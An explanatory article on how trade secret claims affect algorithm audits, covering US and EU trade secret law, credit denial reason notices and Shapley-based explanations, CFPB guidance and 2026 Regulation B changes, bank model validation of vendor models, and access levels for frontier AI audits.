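# Trade secret claims and confidential algorithm audits: from credit scores to frontier AI models

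## What a trade secret is and what an auditor needs to see

Lenders, courts, employers and public agencies use automated systems to score people and predict things such as whether a borrower will repay, a defendant will reoffend or an applicant will suit a job. The companies that build these systems often refuse to disclose how the systems work, claiming that this is a trade secret. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) make the same claim about much of what goes into their models.

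In an algorithm audit, someone other than the builders of an automated system checks it against a stated standard or claim, such as a law against discrimination in lending or a developer's assurance that its model will not help anyone build a weapon. Most audits need at least some of the material that the owner wants to hide. Regulators, judges and companies have mostly dealt with this by letting a few people see the material on condition that they keep it confidential, or by testing the system from outside. How well either method works depends on what the law protects and what material the auditor needs to answer each question.

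### The legal definition

In the United States the federal definition sits in the criminal code. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any financial, business or technical information can qualify, including formulas, methods, programs and code, in whatever form the owner stores it. Congress wrote the definition in 1996 and amended it in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the law that also let owners sue in federal court. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, divides the test into three elements:

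1. The information is actually secret: people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

The European Union's trade secrets law, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), lists nearly the same requirements in its Article 2: the information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret.

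Under either test, information can be a trade secret even if some people outside the company know it. The American test concerns what is known to people who can obtain economic value from the information (before 2016, the text referred to "the public"), and the European test concerns what is known in the circles that normally deal with that kind of information. If an auditor learns a formula and tells no one, the owner's competitors know no more than they did before.

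Protection also has limits that matter to anyone testing a system without the owner's help. American law does not count reverse engineering or independent discovery as improper. Under Article 3 of the directive, a person may observe, study and test a product that is available to the public, unless a valid legal duty forbids it. A contract can create such a duty, so a company may be able to use its terms of use to prohibit a test that trade secret law alone would allow.

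In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), the US Supreme Court described a patent as an exchange. The inventor publishes a description full enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention, and in return gets the right to exclude everyone else, even someone who invents the same thing independently, for a limited term, then 17 years. A trade secret gives weaker protection, since a rival who works it out honestly may use it, but it has no fixed term. Its owner publishes nothing and files no application, and no office examines the secret before the owner starts to rely on it.

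### Telling in confidence and publishing

A trade secret stays protected when its owner reveals it in confidence. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Court in *Kewanee*, applied this to employees and licensees, whom the owner has to tell in order to use the secret at all. They have an express or implied obligation not to use it for themselves or pass it on. The same reasoning applies to an outside auditor, who usually signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the recipient of information promises not to pass it on.

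In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the owner of a trade secret loses the property right in it by disclosing it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential, or by otherwise making it public. The right is valuable because exclusive access gives the owner a competitive edge, which is lost once others may use the information. The Court considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use the data itself.

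In that case, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data on its pesticides to get permission to sell them, and it objected when a 1978 law allowed the agency to disclose much of the data. The Court's decision depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted each batch. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could amount to a taking of property for which the government owed compensation. After that, Monsanto knew the new terms and submitted data anyway, and the Court found no taking. So an American regulator can make disclosure a condition of selling a product if the condition serves a legitimate public interest and the company knows of it in advance, but the government may owe compensation if the regulator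 discloses data it was bound to keep secret.

European law reaches a similar result by statute. The European Union directive makes it unlawful to disclose a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement, and its recitals justify fast court orders on the ground that a holder cannot undo publication. But the directive leaves in force any rule that requires holders to give secrets to public authorities. Under the directive, an auditor may also lawfully acquire a secret in a statutory audit but remains bound by a duty of confidence. The directive also shields people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the public interest.

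Code keeps its legal protection when the owner shows it to an auditor who accepts a duty of confidence, so an owner who refuses an audit for fear of losing that protection is mistaken. The owner may still fear that the auditor will break that duty, but that is a reason for better security rather than for refusing the audit.

### What owners withhold

Owners use the phrase "trade secret" for several kinds of material, and an auditor seldom needs all of them. The category extends well beyond recipes and includes safety test results, such as the *Monsanto* data.

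| Material | What it is | Audit question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The instructions that make up the program | Does the program do what its documentation describes, and does it contain mistakes? |
| Model weights | The numbers that a model learned in training and that determine its outputs | What could an attacker, or further training, make the model do? |
| Training data | The records or texts from which the model learned | Whom do the records leave out, and do they carry old errors or discrimination forward? |
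| Factor weightings | How much each fact about a person counts towards a score | Why did this person get this score, and does a forbidden factor count? |
| Test results | The owner's own measurements of accuracy, bias or danger | What did the owner know, and does it match the owner's public claims? |
| The contract | The terms between the owner and a buyer or auditor | What could the auditor test, whom may she tell, and who could edit her findings? |

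Unlike the other items, the contract describes the audit rather than the system. Without it, a reader of the audit report cannot tell whether the auditor found nothing or was not free to write about what she found.

### Black-box and white-box access

Take an invented lender that scores loan applicants with this formula:

score = 50 + 3*y* − 20*m* − 10*p*

Here *y* is the number of years in the current job and *m* is the number of payments missed in the last two years. The value of *p* is 1 if the address is in a listed postcode and 0 otherwise. The lender grants the loan at 60 points or more.

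Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. An auditor with black-box access submits a made-up applicant who has five years in the job, no missed payments and an unlisted postcode, and gets a score of 65. Then she changes one fact at a time. Six years in the job gives 68, one missed payment gives 45, and a listed postcode gives 55. From these four queries she can work out all three weightings and, by subtraction, the starting score of 50. She has also found that the postcode alone turned an approval into a refusal.

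She was lucky that the formula is a plain sum, and she cannot confirm this with four queries. Suppose the postcode penalty applied only to people with less than two years in the job. Her test applicant had five, so she would have seen no penalty. Or suppose a faulty line of code stored a blank answer about missed payments as 9. Every applicant who skipped that question would lose 180 points, and she would find out only if she happened to leave it blank in a test. She cannot test every combination of inputs, because a system with thirty inputs of ten possible values each has 10³⁰.

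White-box access is the ability to inspect a system's inner workings, such as source code or model weights. An auditor with the source code can read the faulty line directly. No one can read an AI model's weights like a program, but they are still useful to an auditor. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) points out that an auditor who has the weights can mount stronger attacks on the model, study its internal computations and train it further to see what it becomes capable of.

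Even with white-box access, the auditor could not learn why those postcodes are on the lender's list. She would need the lending records behind the score, or the memo in which somebody proposed the list. Bucknall and Chan call this outside-the-box access, and they include documentation, data, deployment details, internal evaluation findings and source code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts code as white-box material and notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. Because the labels vary, an audit report that mentions "white-box access" should list what the auditor had.

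The two papers disagree less than their titles might suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum that any audit should have. Such access provides evidence of how the system actually behaves, works regardless of the system's internal design, and lets an auditor repeat queries easily. An auditor who reads code instead must trust that it is the code the lender runs. Black-box access is typical of most current third-party evaluations of frontier models, according to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, the lowest of which is black-box access with minimal information.

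*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that, leaving resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Owners could quote this observation in their own defence.

### What owners fear

Copying by rivals is the oldest worry, and *Kewanee* shows why courts take it seriously. Harshaw Chemical began research on a type of synthetic crystal in 1949, spent more than $1 million, and by 1966 could grow one 17 inches across, which nobody had done before. Former Harshaw employees formed or joined Bicron, a competitor founded in August 1969 that had grown its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970. Burger argued that without legal protection, companies would spend more on guarding their secrets and on paying the few people who knew them to stay loyal, and that small companies could least afford this.

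AI models have a version of this problem that doesn't require an insider. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions a White House accusation that China does it on an industrial scale. Any customer who can make enough queries could attempt distillation, so denying an auditor the access that customers already have protects very little.

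Companies that own scores also fear that the people they score will game them. An applicant who learned of the postcode penalty could give a cousin's address and gain 10 points without becoming more likely to repay. This is a good argument for keeping such factors secret, but a poor one for keeping the treatment of missed payments secret, because an applicant who raises her score by paying on time is a better risk. The risk of gaming is also a reason not to publish the formula, but not a reason to withhold it from an auditor who has signed an NDA and isn't applying for a loan.

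The fear of theft does apply to confidential audits, because each additional person with access could steal the material. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that the software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential Google material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train and serve large AI models. Meanwhile, Ding was setting up an AI company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

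In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in *US v. Ding* on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his start-up (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026), but in August he threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence about the Chinese government. The theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google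 engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Ding was an employee and no auditor was involved, so the case shows that trusted insiders sometimes steal, but not how often evaluators would. It also suggests that an evaluator with an employee's access needs at least as much supervision as an employee. One precaution is a clean room, which *Frontier AI Auditing* defines as an isolated environment for analysing sensitive information with less risk of exposure.

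### What secrecy costs other people

The applicant who left the missed-payments box blank scored −115 and was refused. She cannot contest the faulty line of code because neither she nor anyone else outside the lender has had the chance to find it, and the lender may not know about it either. Eric Loomis made essentially this complaint in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about a secret risk score that a judge had consulted in sentencing him.

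Secrecy claims are also easy to make. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law article that first appeared in 2019, describes a circular problem. Nobody can tell whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without examining the code, but disclosure might forfeit the protection, so most companies simply assert secrecy, even for material that may not qualify. Its example is breathalyzer software whose code turned out to consist mainly of general algorithms that arguably were not secret. The problem is less severe than the article implies, because a judge or an auditor can examine code in confidence without the company losing protection, though somebody has to insist on the examination. The trial court in *Kewanee* went through the claims one by one and protected 20 of the 40 secrets that the company had listed.

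The economic defence of secrecy also has limits. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) sets aside the concern about theft where the law itself orders disclosure, which leaves the argument that secrecy rewards innovation by stopping free-riders. That argument justifies secrecy only to the extent that disclosure would prevent innovators from recovering what they spent. Disclosure also has benefits to weigh against that loss, because it spares others from duplicating the work and helps them build on it. The paper quotes the law professor Rebecca Wexler on the evidentiary privilege, which lets owners keep trade secrets out of court proceedings. She argues that even the goal of encouraging innovation "fails to justify a total withholding remedy".

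Little deters a company from claiming too much as a trade secret. The EU directive lets courts penalise an owner who brings a manifestly unfounded case in bad faith, but a lender that tells a refused applicant that its formula is confidential has not brought a case, so it does not risk that penalty.

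## Credit denials: reasons given in place of the formula

A lender in the United States may keep its scoring formula secret, but it must tell each applicant it refuses the main reasons why. It does this in an adverse action notice, which US lenders must give when they refuse credit or worsen its terms. The applicant learns which facts about her counted most against her, but not how many points she lost for each, what total she needed, or what else the lender scored.

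The lender writes such a notice about its own system, so the notice is not an algorithm audit. It gives a refused applicant something to act on without revealing the formula to anyone outside the lender. But the lender also decides how to work out the reasons, and the applicant cannot check them.

### From credit files to credit scores

Credit bureaus, the companies that keep records of how people borrow and repay, have existed since the mid-nineteenth century. According to Bellovin's *Case Study*, lecture slides on American credit law, they at first collected mostly gossip about well-to-do people, often from servants. In the 1960s large computers made it possible to collect data on far more people, and academics and legislators worried about giant databases. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970. The act lets consumers see their credit reports, dispute mistakes, and get a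 free copy when a lender has used a report against them. The lender must disclose that it relied on a report, but the act did not originally require it to explain what in the report counted against the applicant.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending, and in 1976 Congress added a duty to give reasons for credit denials. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) finds two aims in the legislative history. Congress expected the law to discourage discrimination "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". It also wanted refused applicants to learn where they fell short, so that they could improve their finances or correct errors.

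The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. The Dodd-Frank Act transferred this rulemaking power to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), on 21 July 2011, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

Neither law at first gave people their credit scores. The most common is the FICO score, named after the Fair Isaac company, and its basic algorithm dates from 1958. Its broad ingredients are public (payment history, debts, length of credit history, types of credit and recent searches for credit), but the details are proprietary. In 2003 Congress gave consumers a right to see their score and the "key factors" that lowered it. Bellovin notes that this right applies in certain circumstances, especially mortgage applications. The Dodd-Frank Act extended score disclosure in 2010, and a lender that uses a credit score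 in refusing someone must now include the score and its key factors in the notice, whether or not the applicant asks.

### What a lender must state and what it may leave out

Under CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B that governs notices, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons in writing or tell the applicant that she may ask for them within 60 days. Once she asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. Some applicants never see the reasons because they were only told they could ask and did not.

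A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a denial. It may not simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. However, a lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year may give the whole notice orally, and a business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it requests them in writing.

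The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, is stricter about accuracy than about detail. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. This applies even when the applicant will not see how the factor relates to credit, as in the commentary's example, "age of automobile". Neither the regulation nor the commentary makes an exception for a factor the lender regards as a trade secret.

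However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that she had not lived there long enough. It also does not have to give a set number of reasons, and the commentary discourages giving more than four because a longer list is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender can keep the weightings, the cut-off and all the lesser factors secret.

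Under the commentary, a lender that scores an application despite a gap in it cannot then give "incomplete application" as the reason for refusing it. In the previous section, the invented lender's faulty code penalised an applicant for leaving the missed-payments box blank. The lender would have to tell her that the reason was missed payments, or something like "payment history". If she has never missed one, she would know that something went wrong and could complain, although she would not know that a line of code was at fault. Another applicant, whom the lender refused only because of a listed postcode, should see her address among the reasons. She would not learn that it took 10 points off her score, but she would know enough to ask a lawyer about it.

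Many lenders decide in stages, first with a score and then with a loan officer's judgement. The commentary requires the reasons to come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring but the officer turns her down, the lender cannot cite a factor from the score. If the lender refuses her automatically because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, it must name that fact.

A notice can also contain two lists that look alike, one of the key factors that hurt the credit score and one of the principal reasons the lender refused the application. For example, high card balances may have lowered a borrower's score, while the lender turned her down because she had started a new job the month before. The law caps the key factors at four, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The CFPB's commentary states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy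 the duty to give the principal reasons.

### How a lender works out the reasons

A traditional scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender calculates how far the applicant fell short on each factor and lists the largest shortfalls. Which reasons it lists depends on the baseline it uses to measure the shortfalls. Here are invented figures for one refused applicant and two factors, one of which is card utilisation, the share of her credit card limits that she is using.

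| Factor | Applicant's points | Maximum | Average of applicants near the cut-off | Shortfall from maximum | Shortfall from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 15 | 60 | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Account age | 28 | 50 | 46 | 22 | 18 |

Card utilisation is the first reason if points lost are measured from the maximum, because the applicant loses 45 points on it and 22 on account age. If they are measured from the average of applicants near the cut-off, account age comes first, with 18 points lost against 15 for card utilisation. Both calculations are correct and use the same applicant and scorecard.

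Almost nobody near the cut-off earns close to 60 points for card utilisation, so measuring from the maximum puts that factor high on the list for most applicants, including many whom the lender approves. Measuring from the average near the cut-off instead shows how this applicant differs from people who only just got a loan. Those people also use their cards fairly heavily, but they have older accounts.

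The commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant with the average of those at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average of all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. The commentary does not mention the maximum. Yet in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) of the US bank Wells Fargo call it "a common practice" to compare refused applicants with a reference at or near the maximum. They consider a percentile such as the median arguably more reasonable. The commentary covers measuring from the maximum only if the results are substantially similar to those from the averages, and in the table above they are not.

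The two methods in the commentary can also rank the factors differently. Suppose the average over all applicants is 38 points for card utilisation and 44 for account age. The shortfalls are then 23 and 16, and card utilisation comes first again. With only two factors, the method affects only their order, because both would fit in the notice. On a scorecard with twenty factors and a notice with four reasons, the choice of method can change which factors the applicant is told about.

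### Reasons from machine-learning models

A machine-learning model may have no column of points to subtract. High card utilisation might matter a great deal for someone with a short credit history and hardly at all for someone with a long one, so it has no fixed number of points. A common solution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from a cooperative game among its players. In credit, the factors are the players, and the lender divides among them the gap between the refused applicant's predicted risk and that of a reference applicant whom the model would approve.

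Nair and colleagues set out a version of the calculation that a bank can run with a modest number of factors:

1. Choose the approved reference applicant.
2. Run the model on both people and take the difference in their predicted risk. The authors prefer to measure risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment.
3. Replace the refused applicant's facts with the reference's facts one at a time, and note how much the prediction changes at each step.
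4. Do this for every possible order of replacement, and average the changes for each factor.
5. Give the factors with the largest averages as the reasons.

With two factors there are only two orders. Write *f* for the model's log-odds, *d*₁ and *d*₂ for the refused applicant's facts, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ for the reference's. The share of the gap that belongs to the first factor is

*E*₁ = ½[*f*(*d*₁, *d*₂) − *f*(*a*₁, *d*₂)] + ½[*f*(*d*₁, *a*₂) − *f*(*a*₁, *a*₂)]

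The first bracket is the change from replacing factor 1 before factor 2, and the second is the change from replacing it after factor 2. The shares always add up to the whole gap. The number of model runs doubles with each factor, so three factors require 8 runs and six require 64. The lender needs only the model's outputs, so it can use the method on a model it cannot inspect. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for its procedure, which shows that a bank can publish how it picks reasons without publishing the model.

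The averaging can hide a useful reason. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant has a short credit history, high card utilisation, a past delinquency (a late or missed payment) and several recent credit inquiries. The delinquency adds 3 to her log-odds of default and the inquiries add 2.5. The short history and the high utilisation add 4, but only when they occur together, so replacing either one removes the whole 4. Whichever the lender replaces first is assigned 4 and the other 0, so each averages 2. A notice with two reasons would therefore name the delinquency and the inquiries.

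That is bad advice for the applicant, because correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower her log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit bureau had recorded her card balance wrongly, she would have no particular reason to check it. A notice with four reasons would cover every factor in this example, but a real model has many more factors.

The lender could instead rank each factor by how much the prediction would improve if that factor alone changed. This fails in a different case, when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad and both are. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the method gives no weight to either. Shanklin and colleagues offer no replacement rule, but they conclude that a lender that uses Shapley values has to justify dividing joint effects in this way, since notices are also meant to help people find errors.

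The reasons also depend on the reference group with which an applicant is compared. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) trained a model on 100,000 simulated credit files and set a cut-off that declined the riskiest fifth. (Agus Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper.) In each of five runs, they calculated reasons for 400 declined applicants by comparing each one with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They did this once with 50 people chosen at random and once with the 50 whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The leading reason differed between the two comparisons for 32% of the applicants.

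In one case, the applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her card limits. When she was compared with a broad sample of people who had just passed, the delinquency was the leading reason for her denial. Those with delinquency histories more like hers used an average of 27% of their limits, and compared with them, her card use was the leading reason.

Errors in the model had a much smaller effect. Because the data were simulated, the authors knew the true formula behind the defaults and could also calculate reasons from it. The trained model and the true formula gave the same leading reason for 93.2% of applicants when the comparison applicants were held fixed. A lender could therefore improve its model considerably and still send people the wrong reasons, or at least reasons that another careful lender would not have chosen.

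Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the standard for approval, since the notice is supposed to explain why the lender did not approve the applicant. That also fits the near-cut-off average in the commentary. The argument is good, but it does not settle which reference to use, because both of Sudjianto and Burakov's comparison groups were already close to the cut-off.

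The commentary forbids a lender to leave out a principal reason, but the choice of comparison helps determine which reasons count as principal. A lender could abuse this by trying several defensible comparisons and keeping one that leaves out a factor it would rather not mention. The applicant would have no way of knowing, and an outsider would need to see the model, the data and the lender's notes on its method to find out.

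### The two CFPB circulars

A lender might say that its model is too complex for it to give specific reasons. The CFPB rejected that excuse in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a policy statement for the agencies that enforce federal consumer finance law. It said lenders must still give specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, explains that a lender may break the law merely by using a model too complex for it to explain a refusal. On that reading, a lender may keep its formula secret from applicants but may not use one that the lender itself cannot explain.

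The second circular, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (19 September 2023), dealt with vague reasons. Some of Regulation B's sample forms contain a checklist of common reasons for refusal, and a lender with an unusual model may be tempted to tick the closest box. The circular states that lenders may not rely on the checklist when its reasons do not accurately and specifically identify why they refused credit. BH Law PLLC's *CFPB Circular 2023-03* relays an example: if an algorithm turns someone down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not specific enough.

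The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a batch of 67 documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) found no criticism of any particular document in the bureau's explanation. The bureau objected to guidance in general, and now wants to issue it only where that reduces the burden on industry. It added that it had less need to offer guidance because it was cutting back its own enforcement.

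NCLC campaigns for consumers and wants courts to keep using the circulars, but it is right that the law did not change. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from Regulation B and its commentary, which the bureau did not change, and the circulars only applied that duty to algorithms. A refused applicant's lawyer can still make the same argument in court, but lenders no longer have a clear warning from the regulator. The bureau also said it did not intend to prioritise enforcing the withdrawn guidance while it reviewed the documents, so a lender that sends vague notices probably faces less risk of enforcement by the bureau than in 2023.

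### What an applicant can do with the reasons

Reasons are most useful when the lender's information is wrong. Suppose a notice gives "delinquent credit obligations" as the reason and the applicant has always paid on time. She can get a free copy of the credit report the lender used, find an account that isn't hers, dispute it with the bureau and apply again. The two laws work together because the reason shows her what to look for in the report. She doesn't need the formula for any of this. She knows her own finances better than the lender does, so she can recognise a mistake that an auditor reading the source code would miss.

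Reasons also help an applicant who suspects discrimination, because they commit the lender to an explanation. If the lender says it denied her because her accounts were too new, but it approved other people with newer ones, it needs to explain why it treated her differently. But she will usually need a lawyer and a lawsuit to see those other applications.

The reasons are less useful as advice. An applicant who is given "length of residence" as a reason does not learn how long would be enough. The notice need not show how close she came to approval, or whether improving the first factor on the list would have been enough. A credit score in the notice gives her some idea of where she stands, but the lender may also have used other information.

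It is harder to judge how well real notices serve applicants. Nair and colleagues, Shanklin and colleagues, and Sudjianto and Burakov all studied methods of calculating reasons. None of them sampled notices that lenders had sent or followed applicants to see whether those applicants corrected anything. The 32% figure measures how sensitive the leading reason was to one choice, in simulated files with a single model design, and is not an error rate for actual notices.

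### What a notice cannot show

Suppose a lender refuses half of its Black applicants and a fifth of its white ones. Each refused applicant may get an accurate notice citing card utilisation or account age, but she sees only her own notice and so cannot detect the disparity. Someone has to compare decisions across thousands of people to find it.

A list of four factors also gives little information about the causes of such a pattern. Bellovin lists questions that a challenger would want to ask about a model: where the training data came from, whether they reflect all communities, and whether they contain proxies, such as postcodes that correlate with race. A challenger can't answer these questions from the four factors, except when a proxy is one of them.

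A notice also cannot show that a model is badly built. If a lender's model gives weight to a car's age because of a fluke in the training data, the commentary requires the lender to name that age, and the notice is accurate. Checking whether car age predicts repayment is part of model validation, which tests whether a model is sound, performs as intended and is used within its limits. US bank regulators have covered validation in guidance on credit scoring since 1997.

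Lenders have looked for group differences, but not because of the notices. Elicitation's *(Un)supervised*, a 2026 newsletter article, summarises interviews with people who work on fair lending. Every institution in the research that was subject to fair lending supervision had a team that tested models independently of the people who built them. Organisations outside that regime largely did not. Interviewees credited supervisors, who could visit and ask for evidence without suspecting wrongdoing, rather than lawsuits. The testing did not always change which model a lender used, and much of the work went into documents justifying disparities to examiners. Still, these teams examined differences between groups, which no applicant could do from her own notice.

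The legal basis for that work has since shrunk. For decades Regulation B recognised disparate impact, also called the effects test, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that harmed a protected group without a legitimate business justification. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule that removes the test, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Another law firm's summary, Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, calls this the first time in nearly 50 years that the bureau has said the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The bureau had received roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, "practically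 eliminates" for-profit lenders' ability to offer special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July 2026.

In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). On 29 October the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over the new rule in federal district court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer 2026) describes a challenge to all three changes.

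Shanklin and colleagues point out that the rule keeps the notice requirements and the ban on deliberate discrimination. They also observe that notices mainly deter deliberate discrimination, since a lender that turned someone down because of her race would have to lie about it. A lender whose model harms one group by accident can describe every refusal truthfully. Under the 2026 rule, that lender has less reason to test for the harm than it had a year earlier, and its notices will look the same whether or not it tests.

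## Banks: testing a vendor's model without its code

A bank that scores loan applicants often buys the score from another company, which may keep the formula secret from both the bank and the applicants. A model that an organisation buys or licenses, and whose internals it may not see, is called a vendor model. American bank regulators made each bank responsible for checking every model it uses, including vendor models, so a bank cannot excuse a bad model by saying that the vendor refused to explain it. The regulators did not order vendors to hand over their code.

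This check is called model validation. A bank that validates a vendor's product is doing an algorithm audit, because it did not build the model. But it is also a customer that wants to use the model, and it reports its findings to its managers and examiners rather than to the public.

### From credit scores to every bank model

In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told bank managers to understand their credit scoring models thoroughly and validate them regularly. Its examiners had found some banks whose staff lacked the training to monitor a model, and some that used models for products or regions the models hadn't been built or tested for. A bank had to show that the people in the data used to develop its model resembled its current customers, whether it had built the model or bought it. Vendors usually recommended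 validation procedures, and the OCC treated those as the minimum.

An example in the bulletin shows why a bank should not leave testing to the vendor. When the developer built the model, there were 60 good accounts for every bad one among borrowers with a score of 200. Later there were 30. Borrowers with higher scores still repay more reliably, so the vendor can truthfully say the model ranks risk. But the share of bad accounts at that score has roughly doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%, and the bank will lose more money than it planned unless it raises its cut-off. The bank can detect this change from its own loan records without seeing the formula.

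The OCC set out the same duty for bank models in general in *Model Validation* (2000). It reported that banks with good validation procedures often found material processing errors in products they had bought, and it called the common belief that vendor models needed no checking because they had "met the market test" a misconception. The OCC gave no count, but its remark is direct evidence that a secret product can sell well and still contain mistakes. It accepted that vendors would not reveal proprietary information, but told banks to require an account of how the vendor had built and validated the model. The next year an OCC official said that examiners were finding more and more fundamentally flawed scoring models in fair lending examinations, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OCC Finds Growing Trend in Flawed Credit Score Models* (2001).

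In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced the 2000 bulletin with their joint *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. It covered developing, using and governing models as well as validating them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a third federal bank regulator, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

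### How a bank validates a model

Under both SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, validation consists of an evaluation of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

A validator evaluates conceptual soundness by asking whether the design makes sense and what evidence supports it. She reads the developer's documents, checks the choice of data and variables, and looks for hidden assumptions. The invented lender in the first section took 10 points from applicants with certain postcodes. Its validator would ask who chose those postcodes and what connects them with missed payments. When a model's theory is hard to assess, SR 26-2 suggests comparing the model with others or using interpretability measures, which estimate what drives its outputs.

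Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of a group would default and 5% did, the bank has to find out why, and it may need to adjust or rebuild the model. Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that uses data from a period the developer did not use to build the model. Loan models take a long time to test this way. The OCC noted in 1997 that a borrower's creditworthiness normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent, and that some kinds of lending need years to produce enough bad accounts for a test.

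Outcomes analysis also misses mistakes about people who never got a loan. The hypothetical lender's coding fault made it refuse almost everyone who left the missed-payments box blank, so it has no record of whether they would have repaid.

Ongoing monitoring could catch that fault. The 1997 guidance recommended comparing the spread of applicants' scores with what the developer expected, which a bank can do soon after it starts using a model. A cluster of applicants with scores below −100 would stand out. Monitoring also covers changes in the data, the code and the customers, as well as loan officers' overrides of the model. If the officers' decisions regularly turn out better than the model's, the model probably needs revision. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 sets no interval.

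### Effective challenge

Validation achieves little if the bank ignores the results, so regulators call for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. SR 11-7 listed its conditions as competence, incentives and influence. SR 26-2 lists them as expertise, independence and the organisational standing to bring about change.

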